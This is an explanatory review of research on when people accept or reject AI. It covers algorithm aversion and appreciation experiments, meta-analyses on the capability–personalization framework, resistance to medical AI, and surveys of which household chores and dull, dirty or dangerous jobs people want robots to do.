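# Why people accept AI in some tasks and reject it in others

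## How acceptance of AI is measured

A shareholder may welcome an AI tool that accurately predicts share prices, but may be uneasy when applying for a job with an employer that uses AI to screen résumés. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), a news article, starts with these two cases and reports research that found people judge AI case by case.

Acceptance means willingness to have AI do a task. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, trace the subject to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl described experts' skepticism that a simple statistical formula could predict better than they did. Researchers didn't test that skepticism in experiments until decades later, and their results conflicted. This is partly because researchers measure several different things under the name of acceptance, and a person can score high on one and low on another.

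### Four measures

Attitudes are the easiest data to collect. Participants mark on a scale, often from 1 to 5, how much they trust an AI or how comfortable they would feel with it. They don't have to act on their answers, and what people say in a survey can differ from what they do. In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), which pools earlier studies, Xin Qin and colleagues therefore record whether each result measures an attitude or a behavior.

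Choosing between a human and an AI is more demanding, because people must live with the result. Some choices involve money, while others are only a click. Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann ran four Facebook advertisements offering dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. According to Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), people clicked more often on dating advice when it came from a human, but the source made no difference for financial advice.

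Weight of advice is a finer measure. A participant makes an estimate, sees some advice and then makes a final estimate. The weight is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant has moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone first estimates 100, receives advice of 160 and settles on 130. They have moved 30 out of a possible 60, so the weight on the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because there is no distance to move. People generally give advice too little weight. Someone who hears the guess of one other randomly chosen person should usually move halfway towards it, but as Logg and colleagues note, people move only 30 to 35 percent of the way on average. We therefore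 can't conclude much from a low weight on an AI's advice until we know how much weight people would give the same advice from a human.

Delegation is the fullest form of acceptance, because the person hands over a whole task. The AI then has an autonomous role, in which it decides and acts, and the person can at most stop it. In an advisory role, the AI suggests or drafts, and a person decides and acts. For example, an AI has an advisory role if it drafts an email for someone to approve, and an autonomous role if it sends the email without anyone seeing it first. A person could give an AI's advice a weight of 0.9 on every question and still refuse to let it act alone.

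Surveys of people's preferences and measures of their behavior can give different results. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) asked people to forecast geopolitical events with advice. Participants preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences had no effect on how much the advice changed their forecasts. That depended mainly on how far the advice was from their initial belief and how confident the advisor was relative to them.

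Algorithm aversion means preferring a human to an algorithm or AI that performs as well or better. Algorithm appreciation means giving more weight to advice because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. The same person can show both, because aversion concerns which one they prefer, while appreciation concerns how much they change an estimate after receiving advice.

### Abandoning the better forecaster

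*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. In the first, 361 participants acted as business school admissions officers. They used facts about past applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, to predict how well each had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts.

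The experimenters randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off each was. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw its errors. A third did both, and a control group had no practice. All participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay in ten more rounds, which paid a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The choice was binding for all ten rounds, and participants could not adjust the model's forecasts, a restriction that itself puts people off using a model. This choice is the closest thing to delegation in these experiments, although the model only made predictions and did not act on them.

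Betting on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for betting on their own forecasts. A later online experiment with 1,036 people replaced the applicants with American states, which participants ranked by number of departing airline passengers. In this task, the human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the model, and the bet covered a single forecast. The original paper shows the choices only as a chart, but the counts are in two reworkings of its data, *An example data analysis* for the admissions task and *Reproducing the original findings* for the airline task.

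| What participants saw before choosing | Bet on the model, admissions task | Bet on the model, airline task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% (59 of 91) | 54% (145 of 267) |
| Their own forecasts and errors | 63% (57 of 90) | 60% (157 of 261) |
| The model's forecasts and errors | 26% (23 of 90) | 44% (111 of 253) |
| Both | 23% (21 of 90) | 42% (106 of 255) |

People became less willing to use the model after seeing it err, but seeing their own larger errors did not make them less willing to rely on themselves. Bad luck in the practice rounds does not explain this, because across the five experiments, 83 percent of those who saw both forecasters saw the model do better. When Dietvorst and colleagues counted only those people, the drop in support for the model remained statistically significant in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison. The exception was a smaller run of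 the airline task.

Confidence ratings alone can miss a preference that appears in people's choices. In the admissions task, participants who had seen both forecasters rated their confidence in the model at 2.63 out of 5 and their confidence in themselves at 2.66, but 69 of those 90 people had bet on themselves.

Seeing the model's errors reduced support for it by about 40 percentage points in the admissions task and by about 15 in the airline task, where its lead in accuracy was much larger. This comparison only suggests that a big enough lead protects a model's support, because the two experiments also differed in their participants and in the number of forecasts at stake. Dietvorst and colleagues presume that such a lead exists. Seeing errors does not fully explain people's choices. About a third of the admissions control group rejected the model without having seen it fail, and about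 a quarter of those who had seen it fail still bet on it.

### The same advice under two labels

Logg and colleagues asked whether people rely more on the same advice when they think an algorithm produced it. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and guessed again. The advice was the average of 415 earlier guesses, so the experimenters could truthfully tell some participants that it was the average estimate of people in a past experiment and others that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates.

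The average weight of advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. Someone whose first guess was 143 pounds would raise it by 9 pounds with the algorithm label and by 6 with the human one. Researchers express such a gap as an effect size, written d or g, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. Here, the gap of 0.15 divided by a standard deviation of about 0.36 gives an effect size of 0.42. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

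People also gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from other people in less mathematical tasks. When they forecast the chart positions of pop songs, the weights were 0.37 for an algorithm's advice and 0.21 for other people's. When they predicted how much one stranger would like another on a date, the weights were 0.38 and 0.26. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result, and the researchers expected the opposite, with human advice weighted more heavily by 14 percentage points.

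Another experiment, by Logg and colleagues, measured acceptance by choice instead of by weight of advice. It reused the airline task and had 403 people place their bets before seeing any forecasts. When the alternative was another participant's forecast, 88 percent bet on the algorithm, compared with 66 percent when the alternative was their own. Some of what looks like distrust of algorithms may therefore be attachment to one's own opinion, which would also put people off a human advisor. Similarly, seventy American national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either an algorithm or a person. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of lay people who had listened to it.

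Appreciation in this sense is also measured only relative to a human advisor. Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from one person out of a pool of 314, and others that it came from an algorithm that drew on all 314. The sensible weights are about 0.5 for the single person and close to 1 for the pooled estimate, but participants gave them 0.24 and 0.34. They preferred the algorithm's advice, yet fell further short of the sensible weight for it, by 0.66 compared with 0.26 for the single person. Whether this is appreciation or aversion depends on the standard of comparison, and much of the disagreement in the literature seems to be of this kind.

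### Why the two results are compatible

Dietvorst and colleagues varied whether people had seen the forecasters' errors. Logg and colleagues varied the label on the advice, and their participants never learned how accurate the advisor had been. The two studies' results roughly agree for people who had not seen a track record. The control groups in the table bet on the model 65 and 54 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent in Logg and colleagues' version of the airline task. Logg and colleagues also make this point, and note that later authors often cite Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 paper as evidence of a general distrust that it did not set out to show.

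Stakes may well affect acceptance of AI in general, but they cannot explain these results. *Who's Sense is This?* (2026), a paper on using AI to make sense of data, attributes the difference to stakes because a bad admissions decision does harm, while a wrong guess about a pop song does not. But all four groups in the admissions task faced the same stakes, and most people in two groups backed the model while most people in the other two rejected it. Support also fell in the airline task, where a mistake would harm nobody.

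According to Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation*, Castelo and colleagues suggest that people may welcome algorithms when deciding for others and resist them when deciding for themselves. That may be true of some tasks, but the airline bets determined participants' own pay, and most participants still chose the algorithm.

The type of measure seems to matter. In studies that ask people to predict from a list of facts, as with the business school applicants, people prefer the algorithm until they receive feedback on accuracy, then prefer the human. Studies of time series, in which people predict the next value from past values, found the reverse. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, noticed that the first set of studies had measured choices and the second had measured advice-taking. When they ran a time series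 experiment that measured choices, the disagreement disappeared. They also found that guidance showing how accurate each kind of forecast was could cancel the effect of feedback. Seeing a forecast fail therefore doesn't always change people's preferences, at least when they can also see the overall record.

### From statistical models to AI agents

Most of the early studies concern statistical models. Dietvorst and colleagues define an algorithm as any evidence-based formula or rule for forecasting, and the algorithm in Logg and colleagues' main experiments was an average. Participants seem to have understood the word similarly. Of 226 asked to define it, 42 percent described mathematics, an equation or a calculation, and 26 percent described a step-by-step procedure. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) notes that researchers now use "algorithm" for forecasting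 tools, chatbots and automated financial advisors, and that most of the literature deals with advisory roles.

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people, reports a small consumer aversion to AI (d = −0.21). If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly picked response to a human would be more favorable than a randomly picked response to an AI about 56 times in 100. The aversion was close to zero in the most recent years, and smaller in studies with more realistic conditions. This average needs careful reading because it combines very different systems. Responses were most negative for robots and other embodied AI. Qin and colleagues found the opposite, according to MIT, with more appreciation for robots than for intangible algorithms. These opposite results from two large reviews in the same year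 suggest that the choice of studies and measures still affects some of the findings.

Today's AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps and take actions along the way, differ even more from the models in the early experiments. Anyone can measure a forecasting model's error once the outcome is known. An agent's mistake may be a tactless message to a client or a file in the wrong place, and people may disagree about whether it was a mistake at all. People probably also have different beliefs about how well agents learn. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants thought humans were clearly better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who can correct an AI in conversation and see it do better on the next attempt might forgive an error that would have ended their trust in a fixed formula. But they might not, since an agent can do damage before anyone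 corrects it. The forecasting experiments cannot show which reaction is more likely, because their models only made predictions.

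## Perceived ability and the need for personal treatment

The forecasting experiments varied what people knew about the forecaster, so they cannot explain why people want AI for one task and a human for another. In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues propose the capability–personalization framework to explain this. Under this framework, people prefer AI when they think both that it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task needs no personalization, meaning treatment that takes account of what is particular to one person. Otherwise, they prefer a human.

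Co-author Jackson Lu, in MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), connects these conditions to two needs. People want the job done well, and they want others to recognize them as unique individuals. Someone might therefore let an AI forecast stock trends but insist on a human doctor, even if an AI would diagnose more accurately.

### Testing the two conditions

Qin and colleagues tested the framework on 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The studies covered 93 decisions, and each study compared people's preferences for AI and for humans. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, coders rated how capable AI seemed in each context and how much personalization the task needed.

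People preferred AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27, 95% CI 0.17 to 0.37) and preferred humans otherwise (d = −0.50, 95% CI −0.63 to −0.37). If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly picked response to AI would be more favorable than a randomly picked response to a human about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second.

The table gives an example of each combination. The averages come from the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* and exclude eight outlying results. The first three examples are from MIT Sloan. MIT also reports resistance to AI in therapy, but therapy's place in the lower row is a guess.

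| | Task seems impersonal | Task seems personal |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable than a human | Forecasting a product's sales (d = 0.27, people prefer AI) | Recommending movies (d = −0.43, people prefer a human) |
| AI does not seem more capable | Running an experiment with human participants (d = −0.47, people prefer a human) | Therapy (d = −0.36, people prefer a human) |

Failing either condition lowers a task's average by about 0.7. Tasks that fail both average −0.36, no worse than tasks that fail only one, whereas they would average about −1.2 if the two losses added up. So one failed condition seems to be enough to make people prefer a human. If so, developers who make an AI better at a personal task would gain little acceptance for it unless people also came to believe that it can treat them as individuals.

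The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it appears from the headline numbers. The claim that ability alone is not enough depends on the top right cell, which has only 27 effect sizes from 14 samples. Results also vary widely within each cell. Where both conditions hold, a new study would have about an 80 percent chance of finding an effect between −0.14 and 0.67, so it could well find slight aversion. In the bottom right cell, published studies reported much more aversion than unpublished ones, possibly because journals preferred such results.

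The ratings have a weakness too, because they came from coders rather than the people whose preferences the studies measured. Each context got one rating, but people can disagree about whether a task is personal. MIT Sloan gives the example of a recruiter who considers résumé screening impersonal and an applicant who considers it very personal. Coders might also have rated a task as personal partly because they knew that people dislike AI in it, which would make the framework look more successful than it is.

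A task's emotional content had little apparent effect on whether people accepted AI. In the supplement, 13 coders rated how much each context involved emotions and logical reasoning. When AI seemed capable, the average was 0.18 for emotional tasks and 0.07 for unemotional ones, neither clearly different from zero. When AI seemed less capable, the averages were about −0.5 for both. People can apparently accept AI in emotional tasks if they think it does them well.

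People were also more favorable to AI in their attitudes than in their behavior, and in studies that showed each participant either an AI or a human rather than both. Appreciation was stronger in countries with low unemployment, and Lu suggests this may be because people there worry less about AI replacing them. Aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use. These comparisons are between countries, so they don't show whether educated people are more averse than less educated people in the same country.

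### Objective and subjective tasks

People's beliefs about AI's ability depend partly on what they think a task involves. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarizes six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. It calls a task objective if it involves measurable facts, and subjective if it is open to interpretation and depends more on opinion or intuition. People considered algorithms better than human experts at objective tasks such as analyzing data or giving directions, but worse at subjective ones such as hiring employees or recommending romantic partners.

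In their Facebook advertisements for dating advice, 2.1 percent of people clicked when the advisor was human and 0.5 percent when it was an algorithm. For financial advice, the figures were 1.8 and 1.6 percent. Clicking takes little effort. Facebook's system also influences who sees an advertisement, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

A second experiment gives better evidence of cause, because it varied the description of a single task. Participants predicted the value of a stock index with help from an algorithm. Castelo and colleagues told some of them that stock prices depend on numerical indicators, and others that prices depend on feelings and intuition. Average reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 with the first description and 0.22 with the second. The description made little difference among participants who also read that algorithms can create art and music and understand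 emotions, whose average reliance was 0.40 with the first description and 0.36 with the second.

This suggests that people resist algorithms in subjective tasks largely because they think algorithms lack the necessary abilities. Wording can therefore change acceptance even when the algorithm stays the same. Boston University reports that an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice drew more clicks when it claimed that objective, quantifiable data was the best way to choose whom to date. Describing movie recommendation as a task that benefits from quantitative analysis also made people trust algorithms more. A company could use such wording to correct a mistaken belief, but it would work equally well for a bad algorithm. Evidence of good performance is a more honest way to persuade people, although Castelo and colleagues found it less convincing for subjective tasks.

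The distinction between objective and subjective tasks cannot fully replace the capability–personalization framework. If people wanted AI just because a task was analytical, impersonal tasks that coders rated high on logical reasoning should show appreciation. But these tasks averaged −0.20, while impersonal tasks with little logical reasoning averaged 0.08. People may still think an analytical task is beyond an AI's ability, and some highly analytical tasks, such as diagnosing an illness, are also personal.

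### Patients who feel unique

In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) studied the need for personal treatment. Participants were less likely to use healthcare from an AI than the same care from a human. They would also pay more to switch from an AI provider to a human one than to switch the other way.

In another experiment, participants chose repeatedly among three providers that differed in type (human or automated), accuracy (81, 84 or 87 percent) and price ($20, $40 or $60). *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2020), a later reply to critics, reports estimates of how much each feature influenced their choices. The average weight was −29.78 for an automated provider, 26.54 for accuracy and −2.24 for price. Provider type therefore mattered most, with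 accuracy close behind. But the weight participants gave to an automated provider varied widely (standard deviation 52.23). If those weights follow a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants preferred the automated provider when accuracy and price were equal.

Longoni and colleagues attribute the resistance to what they call uniqueness neglect, the fear that an AI will overlook what is unique about a patient. They found that resistance was stronger among people who considered themselves more unique, and a statistical analysis linked the resistance to this fear. The resistance disappeared when they described the AI's care as personalized, when the patient was someone else, or when the AI only supported a human provider's decision.

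Given the result for other patients, people may want personal treatment mainly for themselves. This may explain why they avoided an algorithm's dating advice in Castelo and colleagues' advertisements, which concerned their own love lives, but relied on it more than on human advice in Logg and colleagues' experiment, which concerned strangers.

These experiments also make the framework's two conditions harder to separate. If patients fear that an AI will miss something unusual about them, they doubt its ability to treat them, even if they accept that it treats the average patient well. Describing its care as personalized removes the doubt. This objection is about performance, so it disappears if the AI does the task well enough. Some patients may instead want a person to listen to them regardless of the diagnosis, and better performance would not satisfy that wish. The medical experiments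 suggest that the first kind of objection is common, but they don't rule out the second.

### When accuracy is equal

People might prefer a human because they think humans do better work or because they dislike relying on a machine. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates these causes with a model of someone who judges a piece of work. The judge has a prior belief about how able humans or algorithms are on average, and also sees some evidence about the quality of this particular work. The judge combines the two:

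estimated quality = w × believed average ability + (1 − w) × evidence

The weight w is high when the evidence is vague and low when it is precise. In symbols, w = τq / (τq + τη), where τq is the precision of the prior belief and τη is the precision of the evidence. The judge then subtracts any dislike of the source. If a human and an algorithm produce work with the same evidence of quality, the evidence cancels out and leaves:

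aversion = w × (believed human ability − believed AI ability) + (dislike of AI − dislike of humans)

Suppose someone rates the average ability of humans at 70 and of AI at 60, and dislikes using AI by 2 points more than using a human. With vague evidence and a weight w of 0.5 on those averages, the aversion is 5 + 2 = 7 points. With better evidence and a w of 0.1, it is 1 + 2 = 3. With perfect evidence, only the 2 points of dislike remain. One test that follows from the model is to give people good information about quality and see how much aversion is left.

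In a similar earlier test, Longoni and colleagues asked people to compare two providers of skin cancer screening, emergency triage or pacemaker surgery, each with a stated success rate. When the rates were equal, people preferred a human to an AI. Researchers disagreed about the results for cases where the AI had the better record. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed out that participants preferred the AI in those cases. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means no preference and higher scores favor the AI, the averages were between 4.64 and 5.25 when the AI was slightly better and between 5.48 and 5.97 when it was much better.

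Longoni and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that a better record increases support for an AI less than it does for a human, not that people always reject medical AI. Both sides therefore agree that higher accuracy can outweigh the disadvantage of being an AI. This is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the capability–personalization framework, which implies that people will prefer a human for a personal task however capable the AI seems. MIT Sloan gives skin cancer diagnosis as an example of such a task, yet participants chose the AI for skin cancer screening once they knew it was more accurate. The framework may be a fairly good description of people's usual preferences rather than a fixed rule.

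When people prefer a human to an AI with the same success rate, the preference may still partly reflect beliefs about ability rather than only dislike of AI. A success rate describes patients in general, so someone who thinks their own case is unusual may believe the figure and still doubt that it applies to them. In the terms of Antoniou's model, the evidence is precise about the average patient but vague about this one, so beliefs about ability still affect the preference.

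*Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) followed up the team's 2023 paper, *The ABC of algorithmic aversion*, with three experiments that gave equally detailed information about a human expert and an algorithm. In the first, 211 British participants imagined investing part of their income. The expert and the algorithm each promised a return of either 3 or 21 percent, and each either left the final decision to the participant or did not. On a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), the average preference was 3.75, not significantly different from the midpoint of 4. Participants strongly favored whichever option promised the higher return, with an average of 6.20 when only the algorithm offered 21 percent and 1.78 when only the expert did.

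The second experiment gave people £1 to invest, and the average was 4.09. In the third, which was about dating, the human and the algorithm were each 75 or 95 percent accurate at finding a match. The average was 3.5, a small but significant preference for the human (d = −0.23). Accuracy affected people's choices here too, though less than keeping control of the decision did. The extra resistance in dating fits both the objective–subjective distinction and the need for personal treatment, but it is modest for a task most people would consider very personal. One reason may be that a summary table showed the two options side by side, which encourages people to compare the numbers. Dating apps rarely provide such a table.

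Antoniou tested the model with 349 people in Britain in March 2025, using hypotheses registered in advance. Participants judged whether five answers to economics questions were correct and earned £0.50 for each correct judgment. Some saw objective questions with clear mathematical solutions, and others saw subjective questions about matters such as rent control. Antoniou attributed the same answers to human economists for some participants and to AI chatbots for others, and gave a third group no source.

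If lower expectations of AI cause aversion, the human label should help most on subjective questions, where people find quality harder to judge. Antoniou scored each person by subtracting the number of answers they marked incorrect from the number they marked correct. With the human label, this score was 0.26 higher on subjective questions and 0.12 lower on objective ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. Because the experiment found no clear aversion, it could not show whether beliefs about AI or dislike of it cause aversion.

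The result also does not show that aversion is absent. Antoniou estimates that the study had only about a 52 percent chance of detecting a fairly small effect (d = 0.34). The results on the subjective questions are compatible with a human advantage of about 0.9 points, close to half a standard deviation. Participants could also read each answer for themselves, and Antoniou suggests that aversion may matter more when people delegate a decision they may later regret.

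These studies suggest that the AI label alone puts few people off when the work is impersonal and they can see how good it is. A small or moderate preference for humans remains in dating and medicine, but a large enough advantage in accuracy can overcome it. People who object to a use of AI on moral grounds may be less willing to accept it for greater accuracy, but these experiments did not test such cases.

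### Where the meta-analyses agree

The overall effect of −0.21 in *Not all AI is created equal* covers all kinds of tasks, whereas the −0.50 that Qin and colleagues found covers only those where either condition failed. Averaging the four cells in the table above, weighted by their number of effect sizes, gives about −0.23. This rough calculation suggests that the two reviews found similar overall levels of aversion.

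Both averages depend on which tasks researchers chose to study. About three quarters of the effect sizes behind the table come from the cells in which people prefer humans. If researchers had run more studies of sales forecasts and fewer of medical diagnoses, the same public would have appeared more favorable to AI. An overall average is therefore weak evidence of whether people will accept AI in a particular task. *Not all AI is created equal* supports this point, finding that resistance depended strongly on context and was stronger in risky domains.

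The reviews seem to conflict over robots, which drew more appreciation than algorithms in one and the most resistance in the other. The difference may come from the kinds of robots and tasks in each set of studies. MIT Sloan's example of a robot that people appreciate is a service robot in a restaurant. *Not all AI is created equal* found that people trust AI that seems like a useful aid but distrust AI that imitates a person clumsily. A robot that carries plates could seem like a useful aid, and a humanoid receptionist like a clumsy imitation. This is a guess, and neither review supports a general claim that people like or dislike robots.

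A third review, *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), pooled 287 effect sizes from more than 119,000 people and found that reluctance to accept AI was similarly small, and decreasing. An AI's capability influenced acceptance, as did its role, its range of expertise and how human it seemed.

### Whether beliefs have caught up with AI

Qin and colleagues pooled studies from 2000 to 2022, so their data include almost nothing on the chatbots and agents that people use in late 2026. The coders' ratings describe how capable AI seemed at tasks in those studies, and some of the examples are out of date. MIT Sloan wrote that AI had not yet proved itself at running experiments with human participants, but AI agents can now do much of the work of running an online experiment. People's beliefs lagged behind what algorithms could do even in 2019, when Castelo and colleagues noted that algorithms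 were increasingly able to do tasks that people thought required emotion or intuition.

The decline in aversion over time is consistent with people's beliefs catching up with AI's abilities. But people may instead have become used to AI without changing their view of its abilities, or researchers may have changed their methods. *Not all AI is created equal* found smaller effects in more realistic studies, so a shift towards such studies would itself make aversion appear to fall. Exposure also doesn't seem to guarantee acceptance, since Qin and colleagues found stronger aversion in countries with high internet use.

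The belief that AI treats everyone alike is probably the most outdated. Lu says that people often see AI as impersonal and rote, which was a fair description of a formula that applied the same weights to every applicant. But a chatbot can ask about someone's circumstances and adjust its answer. The medical experiments suggest that people would resist such a system much less if they believed it understood their case, unless they mainly want attention from another person.

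In Antoniou's model, prior beliefs matter less when people can see clearly how good the work is. Beliefs about AI will therefore probably catch up with its abilities sooner in tasks such as navigation or fixing a spreadsheet, where people can check the result, than in therapy or hiring, where a good outcome is hard to recognize and may take months to appear.

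## Physical chores, dull work and dangerous work

Household cleaning is physical drudgery, and it is another task in which people can easily check the result. Surveys suggest that people gladly give machines the cleaning, but not all physical work. They want to keep some tiring activities because they enjoy them, and they are much less willing to have a robot look after a person than clean a floor.

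### Ranking 2,090 activities

*BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asked Americans which everyday activities they would like a robot to do. The researchers were building a simulated environment for testing robots and wanted ordinary people rather than roboticists to set the priorities. They took activities from time-use surveys and WikiHow article titles, then removed those the simulation could not handle, which left 2,090.

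The 1,461 participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each questionnaire listed 50 activities, and participants rated each one from 1 to 10 by how much they wanted a robot to do it for them. Every activity received 50 ratings. The researchers repeated four questions to check attention, and rejected anyone whose answers differed by more than two points on at least two of them.

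| Most wanted | Least wanted |
|---|---|
| 1. Wash floor | 2090. Opening presents |
| 2. Clean bathrooms | 2089. Play squash |
| 3. Clean after a wild party | 2088. Buy a ring |
| 4. Clean floors | 2087. Mix baby cereal |
| 5. Mop floors | 2086. Throw darts |
| 6. Clean a shower | 2085. Balayage (a way of coloring hair) |
| 7. Clean toilet | 2084. Play snooker |
| 8. Clean bathtub | 2083. Open Christmas presents |

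Having a robot play squash for you would be pointless, even though squash is more tiring than wiping a bathtub. Mixing baby cereal is harder to explain, because it is a small chore. Parents may see it as part of caring for their baby, and people without a baby don't need the help. The overall average was 5.16, slightly below the scale's midpoint of 5.5, so participants did not want a robot for everything.

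In a pilot, Li and colleagues replaced the word "robot" with "assistant" or "automation" and found no statistically significant difference in the answers. The ranking may therefore mainly show which activities people want to stop doing, regardless of who or what does them instead. Participants also didn't have to consider the price of a robot or having its camera in their bathroom.

The sample was about 75 percent white and 55.5 percent male, and people in their thirties were the largest age group. Fewer than 6 percent of participants reported a disability. Li and colleagues suggest separately surveying disabled and older people, who might benefit most from a household robot.

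### Unpleasant chores and long chores

The ranking does not explain why people want some activities automated. One obvious possible reason is to save time, which companies often advertise as a benefit of appliances. *Why Automate This?* (Ray, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation by combining the ranking with two sets of American government data. The American Time Use Survey records how long people spend on each activity in a day. In its Well-Being Module, some of the same people rate three of the previous day's activities from 0 to 6 for happiness, meaning, pain, sadness, stress and tiredness.

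The government data use broader categories than the robot survey, so the researchers sorted the roughly 2,000 tasks into those categories by hand. Changing sheets, for example, became part of interior cleaning. They left out paid work. For each category, they averaged the robot ratings, the time spent and the score for each feeling. This gave them about 50 activities, which they ranked on each measure. They then compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which without ties is:

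ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here, d is the difference between an activity's two ranks and n is the number of activities. Suppose three activities rank 1, 2 and 3 for automation and 3, 2 and 1 for happiness. The squared differences are 4, 0 and 4, so ρ = 1 − 48/24 = −1, which means the rankings are exact opposites. If ρ is 1, the rankings are identical, and if it is 0, they are unrelated.

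The table shows how each measure correlates with the wish for automation. An asterisk marks a statistically significant correlation (p < 0.05).

| | Everyone | Women | Men | Low income | Middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 0.03 | −0.09 | 0.03 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| Happiness | −0.36* | −0.27 | −0.36* | −0.26 | −0.29* | −0.10 |
| Meaning | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.25 | 0.02 | −0.31* | −0.23 |
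| Pain | 0.30* | −0.07 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Sadness | 0.08 | 0.07 | −0.12 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Stress | 0.22 | 0.32* | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Tiredness | 0.07 | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.11 |

People tend to want automation for activities that make them less happy or cause more pain, but the time an activity takes has almost no correlation with wanting it automated. Preparing food and drink takes the most time of the 20 household activities, but people are fairly happy while doing it, and it ranks last for desired automation. Cleaning the kitchen afterwards ranks 18th for happiness and high for desired automation.

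These correlations are modest. At −0.36, happiness accounts for only about 13 percent of the variation in the automation ranks. Time could still matter, because with about 50 activities, the data are compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.3. The list also includes leisure activities such as sports, which people spend time on because they enjoy them. Including them could hide a tendency to want long chores automated, and could also produce part of the correlation with happiness. Time is also averaged over everyone, including people who never do the activity, so golf counts as about a minute a day, although people who play spend almost three hours on it.

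The robot ratings and the reported feelings also came from different people, so they suggest that people want automation for activities that are unpleasant on average, but they don't show that someone who hates ironing wants an ironing robot more than someone who enjoys it. That seems likely, though testing it would require asking the same people both questions.

Ray and colleagues conclude that women want to automate stressful activities, while men want to automate those that make them unhappy. The evidence for this difference is weak. The correlations with happiness are similar for women and men, although only the men's is statistically significant. The correlations with stress differ more, but by a rough test that difference could also be due to chance. Only six of the 42 correlations in the table are significant, and about two would be by chance even if nothing were related.

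Preferences differ more clearly by who already does the work. Men ranked laundry and sewing much higher for automation than women did, while women ranked repairs, garden care, and heating and cooling higher. The less time men spent on an activity compared with women, the higher they tended to rank it compared with women (ρ = −0.42). Ray and colleagues suggest that people may want someone or something else to do these jobs.

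Middle-income participants tended to want automation for activities that people in their income group found less happy and less meaningful. None of the correlations for low or high incomes were significant, but Ray and colleagues count 1,949 participants in the robot survey, rather than 1,461, and only 2 percent of them, or about 39 people, had high incomes. That is roughly one rating per task, which is too few to show what rich people want, although they are the most able to buy a home robot.

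### What counts as dull, dirty or dangerous

Roboticists often justify their work by saying that robots will take over jobs that are dull, dirty and dangerous. Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous*, examined 919 robotics papers from 1980 to 2024 that used the phrase. Only 2.7 percent defined any of the three words, and only 8.7 percent named a specific job, most often pilot, soldier or farmer. The researchers therefore took definitions from social science:

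- **Dangerous** work results in injury or a risk of harm.
- **Dirty** work carries a physical, social or moral taint. Examples are handling garbage, guarding prisoners and collecting debts.
- **Dull** work is repetitive and gives the worker little autonomy.

Outsiders can misjudge physical, dull and dangerous work. Even danger is hard to measure. Some studies estimate that official databases miss up to 70 percent of work injuries, partly because workers are afraid to report them or can't afford time off. Injury and death rates are also unstable in small occupations. Very few people train elephants, so a few deaths in one year would make the job look extremely dangerous, although in most years no trainer dies.

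Whether people see a job as dirty depends on its status as well as what the worker touches. Funeral directors and butchers both handle dead bodies, but Americans give funeral directors much more prestige. People who do stigmatized work often take pride in it. Dullness is perhaps the hardest to judge from outside, because quiet concentration can look like boredom. For some women in India, walking miles to collect firewood is a time to talk and support each other, even though it looks like drudgery to an outsider.

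Nakajima and colleagues apply their definitions to American refuse collectors. The job is dangerous, with an injury and illness rate 3.6 times the national average. It also has low prestige, scoring 34 out of 100. It is partly dull, since 57 percent of workers say they continually make repetitive motions and only 39 percent say they are free to set their own tasks and priorities. But workers enjoy the variety, their coworkers and the people they meet on their routes.

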